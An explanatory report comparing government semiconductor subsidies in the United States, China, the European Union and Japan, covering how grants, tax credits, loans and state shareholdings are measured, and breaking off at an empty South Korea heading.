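# Public semiconductor subsidies compared: the United States, China, the European Union and East Asia

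## What counts as a chip subsidy and how to measure it

A semiconductor subsidy is government support that lowers a firm's cost of designing, making or packaging computer chips. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all offer such support. Press reports usually compare the totals that governments announce, such as $52.7 billion for the US, 344 billion yuan for China and €43 billion for the EU, but these figures measure different things. The American figure is money that Congress voted to spend, mostly on grants and research. The Chinese figure is the capital of the newest phase of the Big Fund, a state fund that receives shares in chip firms in return for its money. The European figure combines public money with private investment that the EU hoped to attract.

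### How firms make chips, and why governments pay

Chip production starts with design, mostly engineering work done on computers. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Packaging plants cut up the wafers, test the pieces and enclose each one so it can connect to a device. One company may do all of this, but many design firms own no fab and hire a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC.

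Most of the argument over subsidies concerns fabs, because that is where the capital goes. A fab needs nearly dust-free air and a great many specialised machines, and the newest chips require the most expensive machines. Samsung, the South Korean chipmaker, put the cost of its fab projects in Texas at $37 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The owner spends nearly all of that before selling a chip, so the cost of capital and the timing of any public money matter a great deal.

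Governments give several reasons for subsidising chips. The US share of world fabrication capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, while Taiwan and South Korea built much of the new capacity. A worldwide chip shortage ran from 2020 through 2023, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, linked it to long-term risks such as the concentration of factories in a few regions. Fabs cannot easily switch products, and the OECD's *The chip landscape* (2025) found that this can amplify disruptions. Military planners also worry about the regional concentration of factories, because weapons need chips.

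Chip subsidies are also partly a response to other countries' subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (2023) lists foreign subsidies among the causes of chip manufacturing's move to East Asia, alongside lower operating costs, the rise of contract manufacturing and the wish to be near electronics makers.

### The four instruments

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* covers grants, loans, loan guarantees, share purchases and tax credits. Governments can also help with cheap land or electricity, or by favouring local firms when buying equipment, but most of the chip support counted so far takes the forms listed in the agreement.

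A grant is cash that the firm keeps. It is the easiest form of subsidy to measure. The main complication is timing, since governments often pay in instalments as construction advances.

An investment tax credit cuts a firm's tax bill by a set share of what it spends on buildings and equipment. At the current US rate of 35%, $1 billion of spending earns a credit of $350 million. If the government refunds any credit that exceeds the tax due, the credit is close to a grant. If it does not, a firm with no profits has to wait until it owes tax to use the credit. Exemptions from profit tax are harder to measure because they have to be compared with a "normal" level of tax. Suppose two governments each exempt a firm's $1 billion profit. If the usual tax rate is 25% in one country and 15% in the other, the measured support is $250 million in the first and $150 million in the second, even though neither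 firm pays any tax on that profit. The OECD's *Government support in industrial sectors* (2023) advises caution with cross-country tax comparisons for this reason.

A loan is a subsidy only to the extent that its terms beat the market's:

Annual benefit of a loan = (market interest rate − rate paid) × debt outstanding

The same formula works for a guarantee, under which the state promises to repay a private lender if the firm cannot. The lender then charges less, and the firm gains that saving minus any fee it pays for the guarantee.

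Share purchases follow the same logic, with returns in place of interest:

Annual benefit of a state shareholding = (return a private investor would require − return earned) × value of the stake

Cheap loans and patient state shareholders both lower a firm's cost of capital. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2021) notes that this lets the firm invest more than it otherwise would or tolerate heavier losses.

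### One billion dollars, delivered four ways

The grant equivalent of a measure is the cash grant that would be worth as much to the firm. An invented example shows how much it can differ from the headline figure. A chipmaker receives $1 billion in each of the forms below. A private bank would charge the chipmaker 8% interest, and private shareholders would require a 12% return. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the example discounts future sums at 12% for the shares and at 8% for everything else.

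| How the $1 billion arrives | Assumed terms | Grant equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Paid at once | $1,000 million |
| Tax credit | Refunded after one year | $926 million |
| Tax credit | Not refundable; first profit in year five | $681 million |
| Loan | Ten years at 5%, repaid at the end | $201 million |
| Guarantee on a private loan | Ten years; cuts the rate from 8% to 6.5%; no fee | $101 million |
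| Share purchase | Earns 7% a year; state sells at cost after ten years | $283 million |

The loan saves the firm three percentage points of interest on $1 billion, or $30 million a year. Over ten years the savings total $300 million, with a present value of $201 million. The state gives up five percentage points of return on the shares, or $50 million a year, which has a present value of $283 million at a 12% discount rate.

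Suppose a government announces a $4 billion programme made up of the grant, the promptly refunded credit, the loan and the share purchase. Its grant equivalent is about $2.4 billion. A rival government that offers $2.5 billion in plain grants gives its firms more, even though its announced total is more than a third smaller.

The firm's gain also differs from the state's cost. A government that borrows at 4% and lends at 5% makes money on the loan if the firm repays, and the firm still saves the $30 million a year.

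Share purchases have by far the widest range of possible grant equivalents. The grant equivalent is zero if the state buys on terms that a private investor would have accepted, and the full $1 billion if no private investor would have bought the shares and the state never gets its money back. The OECD gives the same range for firms whose shares have no market price.

The OECD's *Quantifying the role of state enterprises in industrial subsidies* separates the one-off benefit of a share purchase on non-market terms from the continuing benefit of a shareholder who accepts low returns. In the example, a private investor who foresaw the 7% return would have paid only $717 million for the shares, so the state overpaid by $283 million. Adding this overpayment to the low returns would count the same subsidy twice, because the overpayment equals the discounted value of ten years of low returns.

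Governments can also change a subsidy's form after awarding it. In August 2025 the US agreed to release $8.9 billion, first awarded as grants, to the chipmaker Intel in return for a 9.9% stake. The dollar amount barely changed, but the grant equivalent fell because Intel had to hand over shares. The deal also freed Intel from construction milestones attached to its main award, which has some value to the company.

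### Who decides what the market would have charged?

Both formulas depend on the rate or return that a private investor would have demanded of this particular firm, which nobody observes. For loans, the OECD estimates the rate a firm actually paid by dividing its yearly interest payments by its average debt. It then builds a benchmark from a base rate, a margin for the firm's credit risk, and another margin to remove the effect of any expected state rescue.

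For Chinese firms, the benchmark interest rate can be based on the Loan Prime Rate, the country's reference rate for bank lending, but critics dispute that choice. Zhu and Guo argue in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, a paper from the Chinese think tank CF40, that the rate works as an average rather than a floor. They report that banks priced 48.8% of loans below it and 41.9% above it in March 2026. If they are right, adding risk margins to the rate makes the benchmark too high and overstates the subsidy.

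The objection has force, but I don't think it is decisive. According to the OECD, state entities hold 64% of the assets of China's largest banks, so the going rate in China may itself be below what private lenders would charge. In the invented example, if the true market rate were 6% instead of 8%, the loan's grant equivalent would fall from $201 million to $74 million.

Chip firms borrow less than steel or aluminium firms and rely more on shareholders, for whom the benchmark return is even less certain. Requiring a return of 9% instead of 12% would cut the estimated subsidy in the share purchase from $283 million to $128 million, so any single figure for the subsidy in a state shareholding is doubtful. For this reason, the OECD's earlier work used two benchmarks, one from a standard formula that ties required return to risk and one from the industry's average return, and published a high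 and a low estimate.

### Announced, appropriated, awarded, paid

Even a total that counts only grants can measure what a government has announced, a legislature has appropriated, an agency has awarded to named firms, or a treasury has paid out. These stages can be years apart. In the United States, Congress voted the money in July 2022, and President Biden signed the law on 9 August. The Commerce Department signed its first preliminary terms with a company in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, and it pays only as firms complete agreed milestones. In August 2026 GAO put direct funding awards at $31.5 billion and payments at $13.1 billion, about 42% of the amount awarded.

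Comparing one country's appropriation with another's payments can be wrong by a factor of four, even without any difference in policy. Some of the gap between $52.7 billion and $13.1 billion arises because the larger figure includes research and other programmes. None of these figures includes the investment tax credit. Firms claim it on their tax returns, so a count based on appropriations omits it.

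The Congressional Research Service made this mistake in 2023, when it estimated Chinese government "outlays" on chips at $322 billion to date and described the American $53 billion as small beside what other governments offer. A footnote shows that the total combines $150 billion from an early announcement, $29 billion in capital for a second fund, and $143 billion from a plan that became public only in December 2022, none of which is a record of money paid.

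Payments are not always the right measure, however, because firms also act on promised money. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper which found that American chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, more than a year before the law passed. The announced sum may therefore be more useful for studying why firms chose a location, though judging whether a firm can undercut its rivals this year requires knowing how much it has received.

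### Which governments, and which years

Counting only national subsidies understates support wherever states, provinces or cities also fund the chip industry. This applies to China as well as to federal countries such as the US, because Chinese provinces and cities run their own chip funds.

Adding local money to national totals can overstate subsidies by counting some of the money twice. Investment companies belonging to the cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan held about 24% of the first Big Fund, according to the OECD. Adding the whole fund to everything those cities spent on chips would count that share twice. The EU's €43 billion carries the same risk because it includes money from national budgets that may also appear in member states' own totals.

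Subsidy totals also cover different periods. The $52.7 billion covers fiscal years 2022 to 2027, an average of about $8.8 billion a year. A state investment fund has no such yearly budget, since it may invest over a decade, sell some holdings and reinvest the proceeds. Comparing Chinese support since 2014 with American support since 2022 makes China look more generous than it is relative to the United States, because its count covers more years. Starting every count in 2022 would leave out older subsidies that paid for fabs still in use.

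### Support given or support received

The last choice is whether to count subsidies by giver or by recipient, which is the choice comparisons most often leave unstated. A count by giver adds up what a government provides to any firm, domestic or foreign, while a count by recipient adds up what a firm receives from any government and usually lists the total under the firm's home country. For example, the US awarded Samsung about $4.7 billion for its Texas fabs. A count by giver records this as US support, but a count by recipient usually lists it under South Korea, where a careless reader will mistake it for South Korean government support. If a table combines the two kinds of count, the award may appear twice or not at all.

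Counting subsidies by the government that gives them is useful for questions about public budgets, but it depends on what governments choose to publish, so those that disclose more tend to look more generous. The OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025) therefore counts by recipient. Company accounts can reveal support from a city or a state bank that no national budget shows. A grant may appear as "other income", and a cheap loan as unusually low interest expense.

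The method covers only large firms and works badly where their accounts lack detail. The OECD reported in June 2026 that many Chinese companies that used to itemise their grants now publish only a total. Labelling subsidies by a firm's home country is also more reliable for China than for the United States, because Chinese firms receive nearly all their subsidies from China, while American chip firms may collect support in China and Southeast Asia. A larger gap for chips is that the OECD's database covers grants, tax concessions and cheap loans but does not yet include state shareholdings, the instrument behind China's 344 billion yuan.

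## Counting support in the United States and the European Union

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion. The Commerce Department manages $39 billion of this for manufacturing and $11 billion for research. The other $2.7 billion pays for smaller programmes, mainly a $2 billion Defense Department fund. The law also created an investment tax credit, which is not counted in the $52.7 billion and will probably cost more than all the manufacturing grants.

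### Following the $39 billion

Congress later reserved $3.5 billion of the manufacturing money for Secure Enclave, a programme to supply chips to the military and intelligence agencies. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) excludes that programme and puts the money available for everything else at $35.5 billion. By April 2026 Commerce had awarded $31.2 billion of this and paid out $13.1 billion. By 15 July awards had reached about $31.7 billion, to 24 companies for 49 projects.

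These figures cover direct funding only. Three companies also have loans totalling $6.8 billion, and some tables add loans and grants together. TSMC has less direct funding than Intel but looks like the largest recipient in the Congressional Research Service's figures, which list TSMC at $11.6 billion and Intel at $7.9 billion. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) reports that $5 billion of TSMC's total is a loan, which leaves $6.6 billion in direct funding.

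The payments total is also misleading, for a different reason. Intel has received $7.865 billion, or 60% of everything paid, because the August 2025 share deal freed it from its milestones. Without Intel, Commerce had paid about $5.2 billion of $23.3 billion by April, or 22%. That share is low because fabs take a long time to build, and the last agreed completion date is in 2033. Nine milestones had passed their expected dates, but no company had missed a deadline that would cost it money.

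Most of the money supports the newest chips. Of the awards made by January 2025, the Congressional Research Service attributes about 59% to leading-edge logic chips, which process data, and 20% to leading-edge memory. Current-generation and mature chips received 10%, or roughly $3 billion, and much of the rest supports packaging and materials. A comparison of American and Chinese support for mature chips should therefore start from about $3 billion in grants, not the full $31.7 billion.

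It is unclear whether some recent awards should count as chip subsidies. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Commerce awarded $765 million to five new companies. About 70% went to three firms that mine or refine minerals or make magnets. GAO classes these projects as part of the chip supply chain, though magnets and minerals have many other buyers. The amounts are still too small to change the total much.

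### The research money

Commerce has cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from the $11 billion set aside for research. The largest was a $7.4 billion agreement with Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national research centre with shared facilities for testing new chip designs and processes. In August 2025 Commerce declared the agreement void, arguing that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. It later ended a $285 million award for computer simulation of chip factories and a $100 million packaging project.

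The cancellations did not return the money to the Treasury. Commerce has since used the research appropriation for three new awards totalling $900 million, and it has signed preliminary agreements worth about $2 billion with quantum computing companies. Actual spending is far lower: GAO counts $507 million, about 5% of the appropriation. Most of that paid for the government's own laboratory research. The $11 billion is therefore still correct as a count of appropriations, but it is almost useless as a measure of the support firms have received so far.

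### The tax credit

The investment tax credit has no fixed budget and covers factories for chipmaking equipment as well as fabs. Congress raised the rate from 25% to 35% in 2025.

According to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, the 35% credit rate applies to buildings and equipment that enter service after the end of 2025. The company must also begin construction by the end of 2026. A fab begun in 2023 can therefore earn the higher rate on machines it installs in 2027, and one begun in December 2026 can keep earning credits for years after the construction deadline.

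Congress had not extended the deadline by 27 November 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on 19 November to add five years, which was before the Senate Finance Committee. In August, the committee's leaders from both parties had called for an extension. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argues that a long-lasting credit attracts more new investment than a brief increase in the rate, because companies need years to choose a site, obtain permits and build.

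Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, takes the opposite view, arguing that letting the credit expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising data centres and the AI build-out. But chipmakers receive the credit, so data centres benefit only if it lowers chip prices. A better argument for expiry is that demand may already be strong enough to get fabs built. The Congressional Research Service reports that worldwide chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier.

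### What the credit costs

The official 2022 estimate of the credit's cost was $24.3 billion over ten years. The main table of the U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures FY2027*, dated December 2025, lists $23.1 billion in lost revenue for fiscal years 2026 to 2035. A separate table lists another $17.7 billion in direct payments to companies, for a total of $40.8 billion. The two estimates cover different decades, and the newer one includes the higher rate, so forecasting error does not explain the whole gap between them.

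Even $40.8 billion may be too low. At a credit rate of 35%, it corresponds to about $117 billion of qualifying spending, while companies have announced more than $825 billion of American chip investment since the law passed, according to 박. Some of that investment will not qualify or will never happen. If only a third of it earned the 35% credit, the cost would still be about $96 billion.

Treasury's own documents also differ on direct payments in fiscal 2026. The tax estimates put them at $1.8 billion, while *Mandatory Funding Levels FY 2027 BIB* gives $3.7 billion. The $40.8 billion is best treated as a cautious official estimate, and there is a real chance that the actual cost will be much higher.

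### One company's grant and credit

Samsung's $37 billion Texas projects, which were awarded a grant of about $4.7 billion, show how grants and the tax credit combine. The share of the spending that will qualify for the credit is not public, so the table uses two assumptions about it. The table ignores the timing of payments.

| | If 80% of spending qualifies | If all spending qualifies |
|---|---|---|
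| Grant | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Credit at 25% | $7.4 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Credit at 35% | $10.4 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Grant plus credit at 35% | $15.1 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Share of project cost | 41% | 48% |

The credit is larger than the grant in every case. The same is probably true of most American fabs, because the median award covers only 14.2% of a project's expected cost, according to GAO. A comparison that uses grants alone can miss more than half of the federal support for a fab. It also misses state and local incentives, which Commerce considered when it set the awards.

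Commerce estimated how much help each project needed to be profitable enough to go ahead, allowing for the tax credit the company would receive. When Commerce made most of its awards, that credit was 25%. Congress then raised it to 35%, but the Congressional Research Service has found no award that Commerce publicly reduced as a result. For Samsung, the extra ten percentage points could be worth up to $3.7 billion, or nearly four-fifths of its grant. If Commerce's original calculations were right, much of the increase in the credit pays for fabs that companies had already agreed to build.

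The Trump administration has pressed for smaller grants relative to project cost. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that 4% or less of project cost seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron, an American memory chipmaker, got below that level by promising to invest more. Neither company's award was cut, and Micron's rose by $275 million. The subsidy can therefore stay constant or grow while the percentage falls, particularly since the tax credit increases as a company spends more.

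### Shares in return for grants

Under the August 2025 agreement, the US government bought 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake worth $8.9 billion. It used $5.7 billion in grants it had awarded but not yet paid, plus $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants, which brings total support to $11.1 billion. Adding the share purchase to Intel's original $7.9 billion award would count the $5.7 billion twice and give $16.8 billion.

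The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its contract manufacturing business falls below 51%. In return, Intel no longer has to share unexpected profits and can no longer be made to repay the first $2.2 billion. Its projects now count as complete once it has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Commerce found that Intel had already spent that much when the two sides signed the agreement.

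The government argues that taxpayers should share in the gains if their money helps a company recover. Intel's chief financial officer has said that the deal is meant to discourage the company from selling its manufacturing business, which the government wants to keep in American hands. By 15 July 2026 the stake was worth $44.6 billion, according to GAO. The paper profit of $35.7 billion is larger than all the direct funding Commerce has awarded under the main programme.

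Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service warn of "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism". A government that owns part of Intel has a financial reason to favour Intel over its competitors, including TSMC and Samsung, which the government also subsidises.

The loss of the milestones seems a more serious problem. The original award included $1.5 billion for a site in Ohio, where Intel has delayed the opening from 2026 to 2030. In July 2025 the company said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Construction was continuing in June 2026, but Commerce can no longer withhold money if the work stops. As a shareholder, the government profits when Intel's share price rises, and cancelling an unprofitable fab could raise that price.

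Later deals follow the same pattern. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government shares valued at $277 million in return for $277 million in direct funding. It also granted rights to buy more shares, valued at about $302 million, in connection with a $1.3 billion loan. Two other recent recipients of manufacturing money, Crucible Metals and Vulcan Elements, provided shares on undisclosed terms. All three new research awards also involve shares.

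### How equity changes the count

USA Rare Earth received $277 million in direct funding in exchange for shares worth as much, so the grant equivalent is close to zero. GAO still reports the money as direct funding, as it would an ordinary grant.

By Intel's own account, the government paid less than the market price for the company's shares, so on that basis the purchase contained no subsidy. Intel did benefit from faster payment and the removal of the conditions, but nobody has published an estimate of what those were worth. Private investors might also have demanded a larger discount to buy so many new shares at once, in which case the deal did include some subsidy.

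The size of a subsidy depends on the terms available when the two sides made the deal. The $35.7 billion gain from the later rise in Intel's share price therefore lowers the eventual cost to taxpayers but does not change how much help Intel received in 2025. A fall in the price would not have made the subsidy larger.

Without Intel's converted $5.7 billion and USA Rare Earth's $277 million, direct funding falls from $31.7 billion to about $25.7 billion. The true figure is probably slightly lower because of the share deals with undisclosed terms. The $25.7 billion is still the best available estimate of American manufacturing grants in the ordinary sense, well below the official $40.8 billion estimate for the tax credit.

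### What is inside the EU's €43 billion

The European Chips Act took effect in September 2023 with a headline figure of €43 billion in public and private investment by 2030. Only about €3.3 billion of that comes from the EU budget, mainly for research, pilot production lines and design tools. The other €39.7 billion depends on national governments and private investors. The law does not fix how much each must contribute, so the total subsidy cannot be calculated from the €43 billion.

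In the EU, national governments subsidize fabs from their own budgets, as the EU has no equivalent of the American manufacturing fund. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, must approve the aid and normally limits it to what a project needs to go ahead. These decisions are a better guide to European support than the headline figure. The five largest approvals for individual projects between April 2023 and February 2025 total about €12.1 billion.

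| Project | Approved | National aid |
|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, Crolles, France | April 2023 | €2.9 billion |
| STMicroelectronics, Catania, Italy | May 2024 | €2.0 billion |
| ESMC, a TSMC joint venture, Dresden, Germany | August 2024 | €5.0 billion |
| Silicon Box, Novara, Italy | December 2024 | €1.3 billion |
| Infineon, Dresden, Germany | February 2025 | €0.9 billion |

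Smaller approvals followed, including €623 million for two German projects in December 2025. Separately, in June 2023 the Commission allowed 14 countries to spend up to €8.1 billion on a joint programme for chip research and early production. Including that programme can raise a European total by more than half.

The Commission may never approve aid that a government has promised, and approved aid may not be paid. Germany offered Intel €9.9 billion for two fabs in Magdeburg, about twice the aid for the Dresden joint venture. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, before the Commission had approved the aid. Any list of European subsidies compiled from 2023 announcements probably includes this money, although no fab will receive it.

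### The 20% target and Chips Act 2.0

The EU aimed to raise its share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors judged this very unlikely, citing the European Commission's own forecast that the share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The auditors also found that the Commission controlled about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the €86 billion they expected the EU, national governments and industry to invest by 2030. That total is twice the commonly cited €43 billion because it includes more private investment.

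The Commission has defended the Chips Act by pointing to the investment it encouraged. This reasonably answers critics who say the law achieved nothing, but it does not show that the EU can meet its market share target, because a region can build many new fabs and still gain little share if the rest of the world is building quickly too.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a successor, Chips Act 2.0, which aims for €120 billion of public and private investment by 2035. Like the €43 billion, this is a target, not a budget. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law. Any EU contribution after 2027 also depends on the bloc's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, and national governments would have to fund their own share.

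## Counting support in China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

China's central government mostly buys shares in chip firms, Japan's pays grants, and South Korea and Taiwan rely on tax credits. The best-known totals for their support are hard to compare, even with each other. Japan's total also covers AI, and South Korea's leaves out the tax credit, its main form of support.

| | Main instrument | Best-known public figure | Years |
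|---|---|---|---|
| China | Share purchases through the Big Fund | 344 billion yuan in capital for the newest phase | 2024–2039 |
| Japan | Grants | More than 10 trillion yen for chips and AI | Fiscal 2024–2030 |
| South Korea | Tax credits and state-bank loans | 33 trillion won, without the tax credits | Announced April 2025 |
| Taiwan | Tax credits | About $2.25 billion a year (a consultancy's estimate) | 2023–2029 |

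### How the Big Fund works

The Big Fund consists of three investment companies, one for each phase. Their shareholders include the Finance Ministry, state banks, state-owned firms and city-owned investment companies. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, CSET, Georgetown University, 2021) quotes a breakdown of the first phase in which the ministry held 26%, the investment arm of a state development bank 23% and the national tobacco company 14%. Private firms supplied less than 1% of the money for the first two phases, according to Bruegel's *Lessons for Europe from China's quest for semiconductor self-reliance* (2022). The third phase has 19 investors, all state-owned.

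| Phase | Capital | Term | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2014) | 138.7 billion yuan | 10 years | Fabs, with some design, packaging and equipment |
| Second (2019) | 204.1 billion yuan | 10 years | Fabs, memory chips and suppliers |
| Third (2024) | 344 billion yuan | 15 years | Equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips |

These capital figures, from Lim's *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (2024), add up to 686.8 billion yuan, or about $96 billion at 2024 exchange rates. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* gives a different figure for the second phase, about $19 billion, roughly the size of the first.

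The fund usually takes a minority stake. The chip firm receives money to spend on buildings and machines only if the fund buys new shares, not if it buys existing shares from another investor. The fund gets its money back by selling its shares, typically after the firm lists on a stock exchange. This can take longer than the official terms suggest. In August 2026 the first phase still owned 11.97% of the memory chipmaker YMTC, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

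### Registered, paid in and invested

Big Fund III's 344 billion yuan is registered capital, which shareholders have committed to provide but don't have to pay all at once. China Construction Bank, a state lender, promised 21.5 billion yuan and has ten years to pay it, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024).

SIA's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021), a paper from the American chip industry's trade association, reported that the Big Fund had invested $39 billion by mid-2021, out of roughly $50 billion in capital for its first two phases. About 70% had gone to chip manufacturing.

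The third phase has moved away from mature fabs. Its most active arm invests in equipment and materials, and has put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, which develops machines for bonding stacked memory chips. The packaging arm has disclosed only two deals, one worth 300 million yuan. A third arm backs designers of AI chips and of the switching chips that connect them. The two amounts TrendForce gives equal about 0.2% of the phase's 344 billion yuan in capital. The fund has made other investments, but firms have clearly not received the full 344 billion so far. That total is also a poor measure of support for mature chips, which Western governments and companies often cite when they complain about overcapacity.

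Some of the fund's largest transactions involve no new money. In June 2026 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, issued 547 million shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to the Big Fund and four other investors in exchange for their 49% stake in a Beijing subsidiary. The deal made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder. Cao (2026) presents it as evidence that Beijing still relies on the fund to finance expansion. But SMIC received no cash, so adding the 40.6 billion yuan to a subsidy total would count the investors' original stake in the subsidiary twice. The fund did gain listed shares, which are much easier to sell than a stake in an unlisted subsidiary.

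Not all Chinese chip money reached a working fab. In 2022 the country's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that manages it. Lim reports that in March 2024 prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery. Wuhan Hongxin, a would-be rival to TSMC, closed in 2021 without producing any chips for sale. Bruegel estimates the company's support from a district government in Wuhan at $1.2 billion. That money should count as government spending, but today's chipmakers gained little from it.

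### Support outside the fund

SIA counted more than 15 local chip funds in 2021, with a combined $25 billion. Chinese state-owned firms are still setting up more. Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds*, reports that China Life, a state-backed insurer, is forming a 5 billion yuan chip fund with a sister company.

Many local funds never raise the sums they announce. Luong and colleagues found that by early 2020, China's 1,741 government guidance funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their 11 trillion yuan target. Through these funds, governments at every level invest in favoured industries, including chips, alongside other investors. Some of the money raised also sat idle. In 2018, state auditors checked a sample of provincial venture capital funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. If the local chip funds had also raised only 43%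 of their targets, SIA's $25 billion would fall to about $11 billion. But these funds may have done better, because chips had stronger political backing than most industries.

Guidance funds also invest in one another. Suppose a province puts 1 billion yuan into its own fund, which invests it in a city fund, which buys new shares in a chipmaker. The two funds report 2 billion yuan in capital between them, but the chipmaker receives only 1 billion.

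Tax breaks are not part of any fund's capital. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Under Chinese rules issued in 2020, firms making chips at 28 nanometres or below can pay no corporate income tax for ten years. The exemption lasts five years for processes of 65 nanometres or below and two years for 130 nanometres or below, according to the Congressional Research Service. Firms in the five-year group then pay half the normal rate for another five years. SIA estimated that these exemptions could be worth more than $20 billion. Chipmakers can also import materials and equipment duty-free.

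Local governments also offer grants and cheap land, and state banks lend at low rates. Since August 2024, a national regulation has barred tax preferences and selective subsidies for particular firms unless a law authorises them, according to KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. Local governments may respond by buying more shares in companies, which would make their support harder to value.

### Where the $150 billion comes from

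The most widely quoted total for China is $150 billion. The Congressional Research Service traces it to a November 2015 paper from the consulting firm McKinsey, when the Big Fund was about a year old, so the number began as an estimate of planned support. A year later the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, attacked China's "$150 billion industrial policy" (Fortune, 2017). PCAST's *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors* (2017), a report by the US president's science advisers, described the money as "public and state-influenced private funds" to be spent over ten years on investment in China, foreign acquisitions and technology purchases.

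Later reports use the $150 billion figure in different ways. SIA wrote in 2021 that China was investing "well over $150 billion" from 2014 through 2030. Bruegel's summary says that China has spent $150 billion since 2015, but its main text says only that national and local funds might have channelled up to that much by 2020. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank, cites a US Commerce Department estimate that China has now reached the $150 billion goal. That may be right, but the original plan included private money and the purchase of foreign companies, so reaching the goal would not mean that Chinese chipmakers had received $150 billion in subsidies.

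SIA gives the most detailed breakdown, but its numbers do not add up. It lists $21 billion for the first phase of the Big Fund, $35 billion for the second and $25 billion for local funds. These sum to $81 billion, but SIA gives a total of $73 billion. The $35 billion looks like the mistake, because the second phase's 204.1 billion yuan was worth only about $29 billion in 2019. SIA then adds more than $50 billion for grants, equity investments and low-interest loans. The funds themselves make equity investments, so this item may count some of their money twice. Bruegel repeats the $50 billion but describes it as grants, tax incentives and loans, with no mention of equity.

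The Congressional Research Service's $322 billion estimate probably also counts some money twice, because the second phase of the Big Fund falls within the ten years that the $150 billion was supposed to cover.

BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) gives a newer total for China of $142 billion. Kennedy's *The Power of Innovation* (2026) gives the same amount for 2014 to 2023 and compares it with $39 billion for the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*. But the $39 billion is the CHIPS Act's manufacturing appropriation, so the ratio of 3.6 compares an estimate of Chinese spending with money the US had set aside but not yet paid. The ratio also leaves out the American tax credit.

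Other estimates are far higher. ITIF quotes Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who suggested that Chinese governments at all levels have probably invested the equivalent of the CHIPS Act "virtually every year since 2014", which would total more than $500 billion. The estimates differ so widely that the Big Fund's 686.8 billion yuan is the firmest number available for China, although it measures capital rather than subsidy.

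In March 2026 the head of China's state planning agency promised hundreds of billions of yuan, possibly up to a trillion, according to Caixin's *China’s Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026). This figure may be even harder to use than earlier ones because it covers commercial satellites and computing power as well as chips.

### Japan

Japan's economy ministry has promised up to 476 billion yen for one of TSMC's two fabs in Kumamoto and up to 732 billion yen for the other. The total, about 1.2 trillion yen ($8 billion), is around 40% of the fabs' expected cost. Sony and other Japanese companies own minority stakes in the venture. The ministry also supports American memory makers in Japan, with up to $320 million for Micron and up to $644 million for Western Digital and its Japanese partner Kioxia, according to the Congressional Research Service. Counting subsidies by the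 recipient's home country would place much of this money under Taiwan and the United States.

The largest recipient is Rapidus, which eight Japanese companies founded in 2022 with 7.3 billion yen. It aims to make 2-nanometre chips using technology developed with IBM. By March 2025 the ministry had approved 1.72 trillion yen ($11.5 billion) for Rapidus, more than 200 times what the founders put in. In November 2025 the ministry set out plans to raise the total to about 2.9 trillion yen by fiscal 2027, partly by buying shares. Much of the earlier support came through research contracts, so counting only factory grants can leave it out.

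Japan's 10 trillion yen plan dates from November 2024 and was worth about $65 billion at the time. Roughly 6 trillion yen is for grants and research contracts. The rest is for share purchases, loan guarantees and similar finance, whose grant equivalent is normally well below the headline amount. The government also hopes for 50 trillion yen of investment over ten years, but that figure includes private money and is not a measure of subsidy. Adding new Rapidus awards to the 10 trillion yen would count the same money twice, since the plan is meant to fund them.

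BCG's 2024 briefing predates this plan and lists only $17.5 billion for Japan, so comparisons that rely on it badly understate what Japan has promised.

### South Korea

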